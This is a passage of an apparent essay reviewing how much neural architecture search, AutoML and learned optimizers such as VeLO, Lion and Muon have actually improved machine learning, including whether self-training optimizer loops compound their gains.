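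Zoph and colleagues also tried random search in the same space. After a short training run, the best network their controller had found beat the best random one by more than 1 percentage point in accuracy. This advantage was smaller than in the 2016 work, which they took as a sign that they had designed the search space well.

### Making the search cheaper

Both searches trained thousands of networks, recorded one score for each, and discarded the weights. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ENAS, a method that keeps the weights in one large network containing every candidate as a subnetwork. Candidates with an operation in common share its weights, so ENAS can judge each candidate without training it from scratch.

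ENAS alternates between training the shared weights and training the controller. It trains the weights for one pass through the data, using candidate designs the controller proposes, then holds the weights fixed while it trains the controller, typically for 2,000 steps. After the search, it retrains only the winning design from scratch. The search took less than 16 hours on one GPU, over a thousand times less computing than the earlier searches. The winning design's error on CIFAR-10 was 2.89 percent, a little worse than NASNet's 2.65 percent.

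Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, did without the controller. At each point where a design calls for one of eight operations, DARTS applies all of them and takes a weighted average:

$$\bar{o}(x)=\sum_{o}\frac{e^{\alpha_o}}{\sum_{o'}e^{\alpha_{o'}}}\,o(x)$$

Each operation o has an adjustable number α, and a higher α gives that operation a larger share of the average. Because the α's can change by tiny amounts, unlike an all-or-nothing choice between eight options, the program can improve them by gradient descent, the same method that trains a network's weights. It repeatedly works out which small change would reduce the error and makes that change.

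DARTS alternates between adjusting the α's to reduce error on held-out data and adjusting the weights to reduce error on training data. Strictly, it should retrain the weights completely after every change to the α's, but Liu and colleagues found that a single training step was a good enough approximation. When the search ends, DARTS keeps only the strongest operations.

| Network | Design method | Search cost (GPU-days) | CIFAR-10 error | Weights (millions) |
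|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-BC | by hand | none | 3.46% | 25.6 |
| Shake-Shake with cutout | by hand | none | 2.56% | 26.2 |
| Zoph and Le's network | controller | 11,200–22,400 | 3.65% | 37.4 |
| NASNet, small, with cutout | controller | 2,000 | 2.65% | 3.3 |
| NASNet, large, with cutout | controller | 2,000 | 2.40% | 27.6 |
| ENAS with cutout | controller, shared weights | under 1 | 2.89% | 4.6 |
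| DARTS with cutout | gradient descent | 4 | 2.76% | 3.3 |

Over about two years, the computation needed for a search fell by a factor of several thousand, a much larger change than any in accuracy. As with Eurisko's heuristics, the search program itself got much better because its human designers reorganized it, and nothing the earlier searches had found helped them do so.

The searches that used less compute also ranked candidates less reliably. *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (2020) compares candidates' rankings under shared weights with their rankings after separate training. The candidate ranked first under shared weights placed somewhere between 15th and 19th after separate training.

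### How much did the search itself contribute?

Earlier NAS papers had compared their methods with random search, but they tried only a few random architectures. Pham and colleagues tried one, and Liu and colleagues tried 8 on Penn Treebank and 24 on CIFAR-10. Li and Talwalkar gave random search about as much computing as DARTS used.

They searched the same spaces as DARTS, using random choice and early stopping. Every candidate trained for one epoch, a single pass through the data. The best quarter then trained four times as long, the best quarter of those four times as long again, and so on up to 300 epochs. Because most of the bad candidates were dropped after a few minutes, the program could try over 300 designs on Penn Treebank and over 700 on CIFAR-10.

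They also tested random choice with shared weights, which was essentially ENAS without the controller. The program trained the shared weights on randomly chosen candidates, then used those weights to pick the best of several thousand more.

| Method | CIFAR-10 error | Penn Treebank perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| ENAS | 2.89% (one figure reported) | 56.3 as published, 58.6 when retrained |
| Random search, early stopping | 3.03% average, 2.85% best | 56.4 |
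| Random search, shared weights | 2.85% average, 2.71% best | 55.5 |
| DARTS | 2.76% average | 55.7 |
| Hand-designed networks | 2.56% average | 54.4 |

Random search with early stopping did about as well as ENAS on both benchmarks. Li and Talwalkar write that it did at least as well, but its perplexity was very slightly worse than ENAS's published figure, and on CIFAR-10 it came out ahead only on the best of its ten training runs. DARTS beat it on both benchmarks, but random search with shared weights matched or nearly matched DARTS. This suggests that ENAS's controller and DARTS's gradient descent over architectures added little.

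The hand-designed networks in the last row were even better, although the one for images had about 26 million weights, while the others had between 2 and 5 million. With no architecture search, an ordinary LSTM also matched ENAS's published perplexity of 56.3 after a program tuned its training settings.

Li and Talwalkar then checked whether anyone could repeat the published results. Of 12 NAS papers at leading conferences since 2018, six came with code for the search, and none with the random seeds needed to repeat it exactly. Repetition mattered because the results depended heavily on chance. Six runs of their own shared-weights method gave average errors from 2.85 to 3.00 percent, a range that covers most of the differences between rival methods. In four trials of DARTS, the network that ranked first after 100 epochs of training ranked last after 600.

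*NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (Yang, Esperança and Carlucci, 2019) ran a broader test of eight search methods on five image datasets. It compared the networks each method found with networks picked at random from the same search space and trained the same way. This baseline is easier to beat than random *search*, because it measures the average random design instead of selecting the best. Even so, the searched networks were worse on average in 13 of the 40 comparisons, and the largest improvement in any comparison was just under 3 percent.

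Yang and colleagues also trained 214 random networks from the DARTS search space. The networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 96.18 to 97.56 percent and averaged 97.03 percent. DARTS's published result is 97.24 percent, only 0.21 points above that average. Changing the training method made a difference of over 3 points. When they replaced the available operations with a deliberately poor set, the average fell by only 0.18 points.

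Within these search spaces, nearly all of the DARTS family's performance came from the spaces and training methods that people had designed. Dietterich had suspected something similar of AM.

This doesn't show that search is useless in general. If researchers narrow a search space until even its worst designs are good, no search method can do much better than random choice. Yang and colleagues also left out compute-intensive searches, such as NASNet's, which had beaten random choice by a wider margin. Eurisko's record suggested that guidance matters more where good ideas are rarer, and an experiment called AutoML-Zero later supported this.

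### EfficientNet

The best-known success of NAS is EfficientNet, a family of image classifiers from Google. Tan and Le (2019) used a search to design the smallest model, B0, and a hand-made rule to derive the larger ones from it.

The search rewarded accuracy but penalized computing. The score of a candidate m was

$$\text{accuracy}(m)\times\left[\frac{\text{FLOPS}(m)}{T}\right]^{-0.07}$$

where FLOPS(m) is the number of arithmetic operations per image and T is a target of 400 million. Doubling the operations lowers the score by about 5 percent, so a network twice as expensive has to be about 5 percent more accurate to break even. The search space came from an earlier search for phone-sized networks, and its main building block was one that people had designed for phones.

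B0 scored 77.1 percent on ImageNet with 0.39 billion operations. ResNet-50, the standard hand-designed network, scored 76.0 percent with 4.1 billion.

People usually enlarge a network by adding layers (depth), adding filters to each layer (width) or feeding it sharper images (resolution). Tan and Le found that each of these on its own soon stops helping, and that it works better to increase all three together. They used the rule

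$$\text{depth}=\alpha^{\phi},\qquad \text{width}=\beta^{\phi},\qquad \text{resolution}=\gamma^{\phi},\qquad \alpha\beta^{2}\gamma^{2}\approx 2$$

The width and resolution terms are squared because doubling either one quadruples the computation, while doubling the depth only doubles it. Raising φ by 1 therefore roughly doubles the total computation. A small grid search on B0 gave α = 1.2, β = 1.1 and γ = 1.15, and Tan and Le kept these values for all the larger networks.

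The largest EfficientNet model, B7, scored 84.3 percent, which only equalled the previous best convolutional network, but it was 8.4 times smaller and 6.1 times faster. EfficientNet became a standard choice for image classification and was later the end point of a well-known OpenAI chart showing the decline in compute needed to train a model to a fixed accuracy.

The search found B0, and the rest of the gain came from the rule used to scale it up. The same rule also improved ResNet and other hand-designed networks, though how well it worked depended heavily on the starting network.

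### Hand design catches up

EfficientNet had a new architecture, a new scaling rule and up-to-date training, while the networks it beat were several years old and trained with older methods. In *Revisiting ResNets* (2021), Irwan Bello and colleagues at Google tested how much of the difference remained when the old network also got improved scaling and training. One of them was Barret Zoph, who had started the wave of NAS research five years earlier.

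"Revisiting ResNets" started with a ResNet from 2015 that scored 79.0 percent on ImageNet. Better training alone raised this to 82.2 percent, and two small, well-known changes to the architecture raised it to 83.4 percent. With a revised scaling rule as well, the ResNets were about as accurate as EfficientNets and 1.7 to 2.7 times faster on Google's AI chips. EfficientNet did use fewer arithmetic operations, which was the measure its designers had given the search. But the number of operations is only a rough guide to speed, and EfficientNet's operations were of a kind that these chips perform slowly.

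Ilija Radosavovic and colleagues at Facebook found something similar in *Designing Network Design Spaces* (2020). They studied populations of networks to see what the good ones had in common, and reduced this to a few simple rules. The resulting networks, called RegNets, beat EfficientNets of equal compute under comparable training and ran up to five times faster on GPUs. The method relied on automatically sampling a great many networks, but people interpreted the results and wrote the rules.

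By 2022 image researchers were more worried about a different rival, the Transformer. This hand-designed architecture, first made for translation, had begun to beat convolutional networks at image recognition. In response, Zhuang Liu and colleagues built ConvNeXt (*A ConvNet for the 2020s*, 2022) by changing ResNet-50 one step at a time, borrowing ideas from Transformers and keeping what worked. Modern training raised accuracy from 76.1 to 78.8 percent, and the design changes raised it to 82.0, slightly above a Transformer of the same size.

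EfficientNet still pushed researchers to improve hand-designed networks, and those who caught up with it could learn from its design. But its lead over the best hand-designed networks lasted about two years, and the biggest change in image architectures during that time, the Transformer, did not come from a search.

### Searching for a better Transformer

The Transformer was also the obvious target for a search, because almost all large language models use it. David So, Chen Liang and Quoc Le tried to improve it in *The Evolved Transformer* (2019). Their program kept a population of designs, made small random changes to the better ones, and discarded the worse ones. They seeded the population with the Transformer, so the search began from the best human design.

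The result matched the original large Transformer at English–German translation while using 37.6 percent fewer weights. At a size small enough for a phone, it scored 0.7 points higher than the Transformer on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a human one. At the largest size, it set a record of 29.8 BLEU.

Developers of large language models did not adopt the Evolved Transformer. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Sharan Narang and colleagues retested dozens of proposed improvements, including the Evolved Transformer, in one shared codebase and found that most made no meaningful difference.

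*Primer* (2021), another attempt by So and colleagues, searched at a lower level, over the basic operations in the program that defines a Transformer, and judged candidates on language modeling. Most of the benefit came from two simple changes. One was to square the output of ReLU, a standard function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The other was to add a small convolution inside the attention mechanism, the part of a Transformer that relates each word to the others.

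In a setup similar to one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, Primer matched the Transformer's performance with a third of the training compute. This gain was much larger than the Evolved Transformer's, and So and colleagues reported that it grew with scale. Some large models have since used squared ReLU, including NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 models, but most developers kept the standard design. No independent group has published a saving of two thirds at the scale of today's largest models, so the figure is best treated as a promising result at about 2 billion weights.

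The most widely used search result is probably Swish, a function that multiplies x by the S-shaped sigmoid function of x. In *Searching for Activation Functions* (2017), Prajit Ramachandran, Zoph and Le had a program combine simple mathematical functions into candidate replacements for ReLU, and Swish was the best it found. It improved two ImageNet networks by 0.6 and 0.9 points, and many open language models, including Meta's Llama family, now use a layer built around it. But other researchers had already proposed the same function by hand, so the search's contribution was to rediscover it independently and show how well it worked.

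### Automating the rest of the pipeline

NAS is one branch of AutoML, and much of the rest deals with more routine work. To predict, say, which customers will cancel a subscription, someone has to clean the data, choose among dozens of standard learning methods and adjust the settings of the chosen one.

Automatic tuning of settings is the oldest part of AutoML and perhaps the most useful. A common method, Bayesian optimization, builds a statistical model of how the score depends on the settings, tries the settings that look most promising, and updates the model with the result. In *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2012), Jasper Snoek, Hugo Larochelle and Ryan Adams used it on a network that an expert had already tuned for CIFAR-10. The error fell by more than 3 percentage points, to 14.98 percent.

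DeepMind used the same technique on AlphaGo, its Go-playing program. Yutian Chen and colleagues reported in *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (2018) that tuning before the 2016 match with the champion Lee Sedol raised the latest version's win rate against its untuned self from 50 to 66.5 percent. Automatic tuning clearly helped a leading AI project here, but this was a level gain, because playing Go better did not make AlphaGo any better at tuning.

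Auto-WEKA, which Chris Thornton and colleagues introduced in 2013, treated the choice among 39 classification methods as one more setting to tune, and used Bayesian optimization to choose the method and its settings together. On 21 datasets, it often did much better than the usual ways of making these choices separately.

Auto-sklearn, from Matthias Feurer and colleagues (2015), added data preparation, for a total of 110 settings. It combined the best models from a search instead of keeping only the top one. It also began each search with settings that had worked on similar problems, which its developers had found by running it on 140 earlier datasets and storing the best settings for each. Auto-sklearn won the first phase of an international AutoML competition and clearly outperformed Auto-WEKA.

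This memory comes closer to a closed loop than anything in NAS, because the results of past searches improved later ones. *Auto-sklearn 2.0* (Feurer et al., 2020) went further by using machine learning to choose the program's own search strategy for each new problem. It achieved more in 10 minutes than the old version had in an hour.

That is a considerable gain, but each idea of this kind helps mainly once. A good starting point lets the program skip the early part of a search, and once it starts near the best available settings, there is little left to skip. The memory also can't add a new learning method to the fixed list the program chooses from. Adding one requires a person, or a search space that includes methods nobody has written down yet.

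### AutoML-Zero

Esteban Real, Chen Liang, David So and Quoc Le built a search space of that kind in *AutoML-Zero* (2020). It contained about 65 basic mathematical operations, such as adding numbers, multiplying vectors and drawing random values, but no ready-made layers, neural networks or rule for learning. Each candidate was a short program with one part to set up its memory, one to make a prediction, and one to learn from the right answer.

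All the candidates began empty. At each step the search picked the best of a small random sample, copied it, and changed the copy at random, for example by inserting or replacing an instruction. It then added the copy to the population and removed the oldest member. Because the test problems were tiny, one processor core could try thousands of candidates per second.

In this search space, evolution found good programs much more often than random search, even on very simple problems, and its advantage grew as the problems got harder. The DARTS result was the opposite because almost every candidate in the DARTS space works well, while almost every candidate in this one does nothing useful.

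The search reinvented two-layer neural networks and backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how each weight should change. The best evolved program was about 84 percent accurate on CIFAR-10 problems simplified to telling two classes apart, compared with about 82 percent for a hand-tuned two-layer network. Real and colleagues found that the program used several techniques researchers already knew, such as adding noise to the inputs and averaging the weights over time. With very little training data, the search produced something resembling dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network to stop it from memorizing its examples.

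It is impressive that a search can find these ideas starting from arithmetic, and the result answers the complaint that AutoML only rearranges parts that people have made. But this freer search needed much more computing for each discovery, and the ideas it found were mostly decades old. It was also run on problems far smaller than those researchers cared about by 2020. Google researchers later got more practical results by applying the same approach to optimizers alone, starting from a good existing optimizer.

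### Where the fields stand in 2025–2026

Jeong, Kim and Kim write in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) that NAS methods are still limited to hand-made search spaces, which experts have to rebuild for each new task. Researchers have recently tried to give some of the experts' work to language models. *CoLLM-NAS* (2025) uses them in place of a conventional search algorithm. In *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026), an algorithm directs the search and a language model makes only local design decisions.

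Jeong and colleagues have a language model write a first design and mark which of its parts are interchangeable. This defines a search space without human work. A conventional NAS program then explores this space. The combination beat the published results, including expert designs, on 11 of 17 tasks. The language model found good designs quickly but then stopped improving, and the conventional search made further gains. Only sufficiently capable language models could set up a usable search space.

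AutoML for tables of data is mature, and cloud providers sell it as a service. AutoGluon, an open-source tool from Amazon, beat 99 percent of the human participants in two online data-science competitions after four hours of training, according to the 2020 paper that introduced it. TabPFN, which Noah Hollmann and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, avoids most of the search by using a single Transformer trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. On small tables, it predicted better in about three seconds than a combination of the strongest older methods did after four hours of tuning.

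Among developers of large language models, NVIDIA has published the clearest account of using NAS. In *Puzzle* (2024), Akhiad Bercovich and colleagues started from Meta's Llama model with 70 billion weights and searched for more efficient replacements for its layers. The resulting model had 51 billion weights, ran 2.17 times as fast on one GPU, and kept 98.4 percent of the original's accuracy. NVIDIA used the method again in 2025 to shrink the largest Llama 3.1 model. The method makes these models cheaper to run, but the search began with a network that people had already designed and trained.

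In its 2024 report on Llama 3, Meta describes a standard Transformer with minor changes and credits the model's progress mainly to better data and larger scale. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose little about how they choose architectures for their flagship models. They may well use neural architecture search internally, but they don't appear to have publicly credited it with designing any of those models.

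## How far did learned optimizers improve training, including their own?

Architecture search changes a network's design but not its optimizer, the rule that determines how much each weight changes at every step of training. A better optimizer could save a lot of money. Most of the cost of training a large language model goes into pretraining, the long first run on huge amounts of text. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretraining accounted for over 95 percent of the total training cost of DeepSeek V3, a Chinese language model.

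Optimizers are also an unusually direct test of whether gains can compound. A learned optimizer is a neural network, so another learned optimizer could train it. In 2021 researchers at Google built a loop of this kind, and it sped up as it ran. A year later, their most capable optimizer failed when they used it to train a copy of itself.

### What an optimizer does

Training starts from random weights and a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. For each weight w, the computer calculates a gradient g, which is how steeply the loss rises as w increases. It estimates this from a small batch of examples. The simplest optimizer, gradient descent, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

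$$w \leftarrow w-\alpha g$$

Someone has to choose the learning rate α. If α is 0.01 and the gradient is 0.5, the weight falls by 0.005. Training diverges, meaning the loss grows instead of shrinking, if α is too large, and takes far too long if α is too small. The best value differs from one weight to another.

Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014, deals with this by keeping two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. Leaving out a correction for the first few steps, the rule is

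$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m+(1-\beta_1)g,\qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v+(1-\beta_2)g^2,\qquad w \leftarrow w-\alpha\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

where β₁ and β₂ are typically 0.9 and 0.999, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose a weight's gradient is 0.5 at every step. Then m and √v are both 0.5, their ratio is 1, and the weight moves by α. If the gradient is always 0.005, the ratio is still 1 and the weight still moves by α. But if the gradient keeps switching between 0.5 and −0.5, m stays close to zero and the weight hardly moves. Adam therefore takes full steps where the gradients agree and small ones where they conflict.

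A variant called AdamW, which also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, became the standard choice for language models. People usually run Adam and AdamW with a schedule that lowers α towards the end of training, and this schedule affects comparisons with learned optimizers.

### Replacing the rule with a network

A learned optimizer replaces αg with the output of a small neural network:

$$w \leftarrow w-U(g,\dots;\theta)$$

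Here θ stands for the small network's weights, and the dots stand for any other inputs, such as running averages or the current loss. *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues, 2016) used an LSTM for U and applied it separately to each weight of the model being trained, so the same optimizer could train models of different sizes. The LSTM beat standard hand-designed optimizers on the kinds of task it had trained on, and also did well on new tasks with a similar structure.

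Meta-training is the process of finding a good θ. It consists of one training loop inside another. In the inner loop, the optimizer trains some model for N steps. The outer loop then scores the result, for example by the model's final loss, and changes θ to improve the score. Averaged over many tasks, the quantity to minimize is

$$L(\theta)=\text{average of }\ell_N\big(w_N(\theta)\big)$$

where w_N(θ) are the weights that the model ends up with after N steps, and ℓ_N is its loss at that point.

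The early work calculated the gradient of L by tracing the effect of θ back through every inner step, which was practical only for short runs of about 20 steps. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2020) used evolution strategies instead. This method adds a small random change to θ in one run and subtracts the same change in another, then moves θ towards whichever did better. Because it doesn't trace anything back, the inner runs can be much longer, but it requires very many of them.

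Metz and colleagues meta-trained an optimizer on about 6,000 small tasks, using 1,024 processors at a time, and found that training on more tasks made it much better on unfamiliar ones. It beat every hand-designed optimizer that used the same settings on all tasks, and roughly equalled Adam when Adam was modestly tuned for each task. On a reduced version of ImageNet, it was slightly worse than tuned Adam.

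### Optimizers that trained one another

The same 2020 paper includes a first attempt at self-training. Metz and colleagues had trained their learned optimizer with Adam, and they then used it in place of Adam to train new optimizers from scratch. For 10,000 outer steps, it did about as well as Adam with hand-tuned settings. After that, the new optimizers got worse. The team attributed this to the first optimizer's meta-training, which had used runs of no more than 10,000 steps and, in their view, needed longer ones.

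"Tasks, Stability, Architecture, and Compute" compares using a learned optimizer to train new ones to the first time a compiler can compile itself. The comparison fits because the new optimizers were about as good as those Adam would have produced, and nothing in the experiment made the next round better than the last.

In *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) used learned optimizers to train one another, with no hand-designed optimizer at any stage. They started with ten optimizers whose weights were all random. They ran each one on small tasks, such as classifying images and modelling text, and another optimizer in the group used the results to update its weights, which Adam usually does in meta-training.

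About every three hours, the program picked two of the optimizers at random and compared them on 100 tasks. It kept the weights of the better one, together with the optimizer that had been training it. Half the time, it then assigned a different optimizer from the group as the trainer. One time in ten, it also changed the number of practice steps before each update, choosing 200, 300, 400 or 800. The process ran for ten days on a cluster of 500,000 processor cores.

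The optimizers began as random networks training other random networks, so at first they either diverged or learned very slowly. After several days, they roughly matched Adam with one fixed learning rate for every task. Because they were also training one another, their improvement sped up meta-training. By the end, they beat Adam even when its learning rate was tuned separately for each task. Metz and colleagues called this a "positive feedback loop" and one of the first cases of a machine learning system speeding up its own learning by training itself.

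For part of the run, each equal stretch of time seems to have brought a larger improvement than the last, so the gain factor k was probably above 1. This is the clearest case of k above 1 in any of the programs so far, and it happened without anyone deleting the bad results each morning, as Lenat did with Eurisko.

But the optimizers started out almost useless. A learner that goes from random to competent has a lot of easy progress to make, and most of the acceleration came before the optimizers matched Adam. Compounding depends on whether it would have continued beyond that point. The paper reports no plateau, but it also reports nothing after the tenth day and doesn't give the size of successive gains. It doesn't include a run in which Adam trained the same ten optimizers, so we can't tell whether self-training was faster than training with Adam. The final comparison with Adam used the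 same family of tasks that the optimizers had practised on.

People had also fixed the tasks, the selection procedure and the form of the optimizers in advance. The loop could find better values for θ, but it couldn't redesign the network that θ belonged to. The same group later built a much larger optimizer and tried to have it train itself, which gave better evidence about the loop's limits.

### VeLO

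*VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) scaled up meta-training about as far as anyone has. The team used between 1,000 and 4,000 of Google's AI chips (TPUs) for about four weeks, and put the total at roughly 4,000 TPU-months. They used a hundred times as much compute and a thousand times as many tasks as they had for their 2020 optimizer.

VeLO has two levels because running a large network separately for each of a model's millions of weights would take too much computation. An LSTM processes each layer's weight matrix as a whole, using inputs that include averages of the gradients, the current loss and the fraction of training completed. It produces the weights of a tiny network with four units per layer, which calculates the change to each individual weight. Every matrix therefore gets its own update rule, which can change during training. The user sets only the total number of steps,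 not a learning rate.

The team tested VeLO on 83 small tasks, each taking less than an hour on one chip. They measured its speed by how long Adam with a tuned learning rate took to reach the loss VeLO reached after 10,000 steps. VeLO was faster on all 83 tasks, more than 4 times as fast on about half of them, and more than 16 times as fast on over 14 percent. On over 85 percent of the tasks, a single run of VeLO also beat the best of 1,000 runs with different settings of NAdamW, a relative of AdamW.

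VeLO did worse on tasks less like its practice tasks. It fell behind hand-designed optimizers on models with more than about 500 million weights, and very few of its practice models had as many as 25 million. When the team used VeLO to train a language model with 8 billion weights, training was unstable. The result was worse than with Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam, even though Adafactor had not been tuned for the job and used only a quarter as many examples per step.

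VeLO also had trouble with long runs. On a network that predicts the properties of crystals, 46,000 steps of VeLO beat 184,000 steps of the usual optimizer. But with 200,000 steps or more, VeLO did worse than both the usual optimizer and its own shorter runs. None of its practice runs had been longer than 200,000 steps. This is a serious weakness in an optimizer meant to save computing, because most of the spending goes to the largest models and the longest runs.

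The team also used VeLO to train other learned optimizers, and it sometimes matched or beat Adam on simple ones. They then used VeLO to train a new copy of its own architecture in a full-scale test on about 4,000 machines. The loss fell at first, but training diverged after about 500 steps. VeLO successfully trained the simpler 2020 design, which kept improving.

Metz and colleagues concluded that self-improving optimizers were "currently out of reach". They thought training an optimizer was too unlike VeLO's practice tasks, even though a few of those tasks had involved learned optimizers. They also judged the optimizers from the earlier self-training experiments too unreliable to take over meta-training by themselves. The 2021 loop had worked with simpler optimizers but failed with a more capable design.

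### Did VeLO's speed-ups hold up?

In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) independently tested VeLO on four tasks from MLCommons, an industry group that runs shared benchmarks. The tasks were recognizing photographs, reconstructing medical scans, predicting clicks on advertisements and predicting properties of molecules. They compared VeLO with five hand-designed optimizers left at default settings rather than tuned for each task.

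Each task had a target, and the optimizers were scored on how quickly they reached it, in both hours and steps. Scores ranged from 0, for an optimizer that never reached a target in time, to 1, for one that was always first. Targets were set separately for the training data and for validation data, meaning examples the model had not trained on.

| Optimizer | Training, by time | Training, by steps | Validation, by time | Validation, by steps |
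|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| NAdamW | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| NAdam | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| Gradient descent with momentum (two versions) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| VeLO, given the full step count | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| VeLO, given 75% of the step count | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

On the training data, Adam reached all four targets first, and VeLO reached only one within the time limit. VeLO did not reliably find better solutions either. After a fixed number of steps, it had the lowest training loss on one task and the lowest validation loss on another.

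The last row of the table tests the claim that VeLO needs no tuning. VeLO plans its run from the total step count it is given, so a smaller number shortens its schedule. With the full count, it reached the training target for molecules but missed the one for advertisements. With 75 percent of the count, it reached the target for advertisements but missed the one for molecules. A user who wants good results would therefore have to try several step counts, much as an Adam user tries several learning rates.

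In the comparison by time, VeLO reached three of the four validation targets, while no other optimizer reached more than two. Rezk and colleagues suggest that this was partly an accident. Several of the models were overfitting, fitting the training data so closely that they got worse on new data. VeLO reduced the training loss less and took fewer steps per hour, so it stopped short of the worst overfitting. That explanation is plausible, but a user who cares about performance on new data would still benefit.

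The two evaluations differ so much partly because they used different tasks. VeLO's 83 test tasks resembled its practice tasks, while the MLCommons models are larger and less familiar. The VeLO team had also tested VeLO on six MLCommons tasks, and reported that it matched or beat the best of 20 runs of Adam on five of them. But they compared it only with Adam, and different optimizers tend to do best on different tasks. The two teams' results even conflict on the molecule task, which was the only one VeLO failed in its developers' test and the only one on which Rezk and colleagues found that it reached the lowest training loss.

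Another reason is that the headline figures compared VeLO with a basic version of Adam. For the 83 tasks, the VeLO team tuned this Adam's learning rate but reserved the schedule for lowering it, along with other extra settings, for NAdamW. VeLO had learned to shrink its steps near the end of training, which makes the loss drop sharply. Some of the fourfold speed-up therefore probably came from having a schedule, which Adam users normally add by hand. Rezk and colleagues included one in their version of Adam.

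VeLO is impressive on small models of familiar kinds, but the evidence doesn't support a general fourfold speed-up. Without one, VeLO seems unlikely to save as much compute as the 4,000 TPU-months used to train it.

### Lion, an optimizer found by program search

In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched for an optimizer that was a short program rather than a neural network. Their approach was inspired by AutoML-Zero, whose creators were also on the team, but their search started from AdamW instead of empty programs. It could combine 45 mathematical functions, and each mutation inserted, deleted or altered one line.

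Good programs were very rare in this space. A random search of over two million programs found none that performed nearly as well as AdamW. Evolutionary search did much better than random search and also beat a search that only tuned the numbers in AdamW, even though those two searches each had four times as much computing. Evolution had also beaten random search in AutoML-Zero.

Each candidate had to train a small model in under 20 minutes on one chip. The entire search used about 3,000 TPU-days, a fortieth of VeLO's total, ignoring differences between the chips. Chen and colleagues' target models were over 10,000 times larger, and many programs that did well on small models did worse as the models grew. In half of 50 searches, scores on a task 500 times larger began to fall early, while scores on the small tasks were still rising. The team therefore tested promising programs on a series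 of larger tasks before choosing one.

The program they chose contained some odd steps. It took the arcsine of the gradient, for example, and calculated a hyperbolic cosine that it never used. After people had removed what was unnecessary, this rule remained, which they named Lion:

$$w \leftarrow w-\alpha\big[\operatorname{sign}(\beta_1 m+(1-\beta_1)g)+\lambda w\big],\qquad m \leftarrow \beta_2 m+(1-\beta_2)g$$

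The sign function turns every positive number into 1 and every negative number into −1. Apart from the small shrinkage term λw, Lion therefore moves every weight by the same amount, and only the direction varies. It uses less memory than Adam because it keeps one running average per weight instead of two.

Chen and colleagues reported that Lion, an optimizer found by automated search, raised the accuracy of some image classifiers by up to 2 percentage points and cut the computing for one kind of image pretraining by up to a factor of five. On language models, it performed similarly to Adam or better. Google used it in the system that predicts clicks on search advertisements. But on some of the largest language and image-text datasets, Chen and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between Lion and AdamW.

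Researchers had already designed optimizers that use only the sign of the gradient, so Lion was a useful variation on a known idea. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a separate evolutionary search that also produced sign-based updates, though it kept part of Adam's rule. This makes it less likely that Lion was a fluke. However, the second search compared optimizers on runs of only 500 steps, and the results may not hold for runs of 500,000.

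Lion did little to improve the search that produced it. When progress stalled, Chen and colleagues restarted the search from the best program it had found, and this brought some further improvement. But a better optimizer in the population doesn't improve the way mutations are generated, so the next search would start from a better program and mutate it in the same way.

### Muon, and what happens as models grow

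Human researchers designed Muon, the best-known recent rival to AdamW. Keller Jordan and colleagues published it in 2024. Most of a network's weights belong to matrices, and Muon adjusts each matrix as a whole, whereas Adam and Lion adjust each weight separately.

A matrix stretches its inputs, usually much more in some directions than in others. If Muon's running average of gradients for a matrix is M, it can be written as M = UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the amounts of stretching and U and V contain the directions. Muon replaces every amount in Σ with 1:

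$$W \leftarrow W-\alpha\,UV^{\top}$$

For example, if the gradients would change the matrix by 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, Muon changes it equally in both. Lion does something similar to single numbers, using the sign function to discard size and keep direction. Calculating U and V exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates the result with five rounds of matrix multiplication.

Other researchers reported that Muon trained models twice as fast as AdamW, and the inventors of several other new optimizers made similar claims. Wen and colleagues suspected that these comparisons used a badly tuned AdamW. They found that changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million weights, which would account for many of the claimed speedups.

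They then compared 11 optimizers on language models with 130 million to 1.2 billion weights, tuning each optimizer carefully. To measure speed, they calculated how much more data AdamW would need to reach the same loss. On the smallest models, the best optimizers were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Muon and similar methods were about 1.3 times as fast on models of up to 520 million weights, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. At that size, Muon still reached a lower loss but no longer did better on other tests, averaging 66.98 on ten benchmarks compared with 67.15 for AdamW.

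Lion was up to 5 percent slower than AdamW, and the gap widened as the models grew. It still uses less memory, but its large savings in training compute on image models did not carry over to language models.

Wen and colleagues' trend predicts that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights. I would not put much weight on that forecast, because it extrapolates from 16 runs to a model about six times larger than any they trained. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights. Companies don't normally risk a run that large on an optimizer they expect to be worse, but Moonshot's choice is not a controlled comparison.

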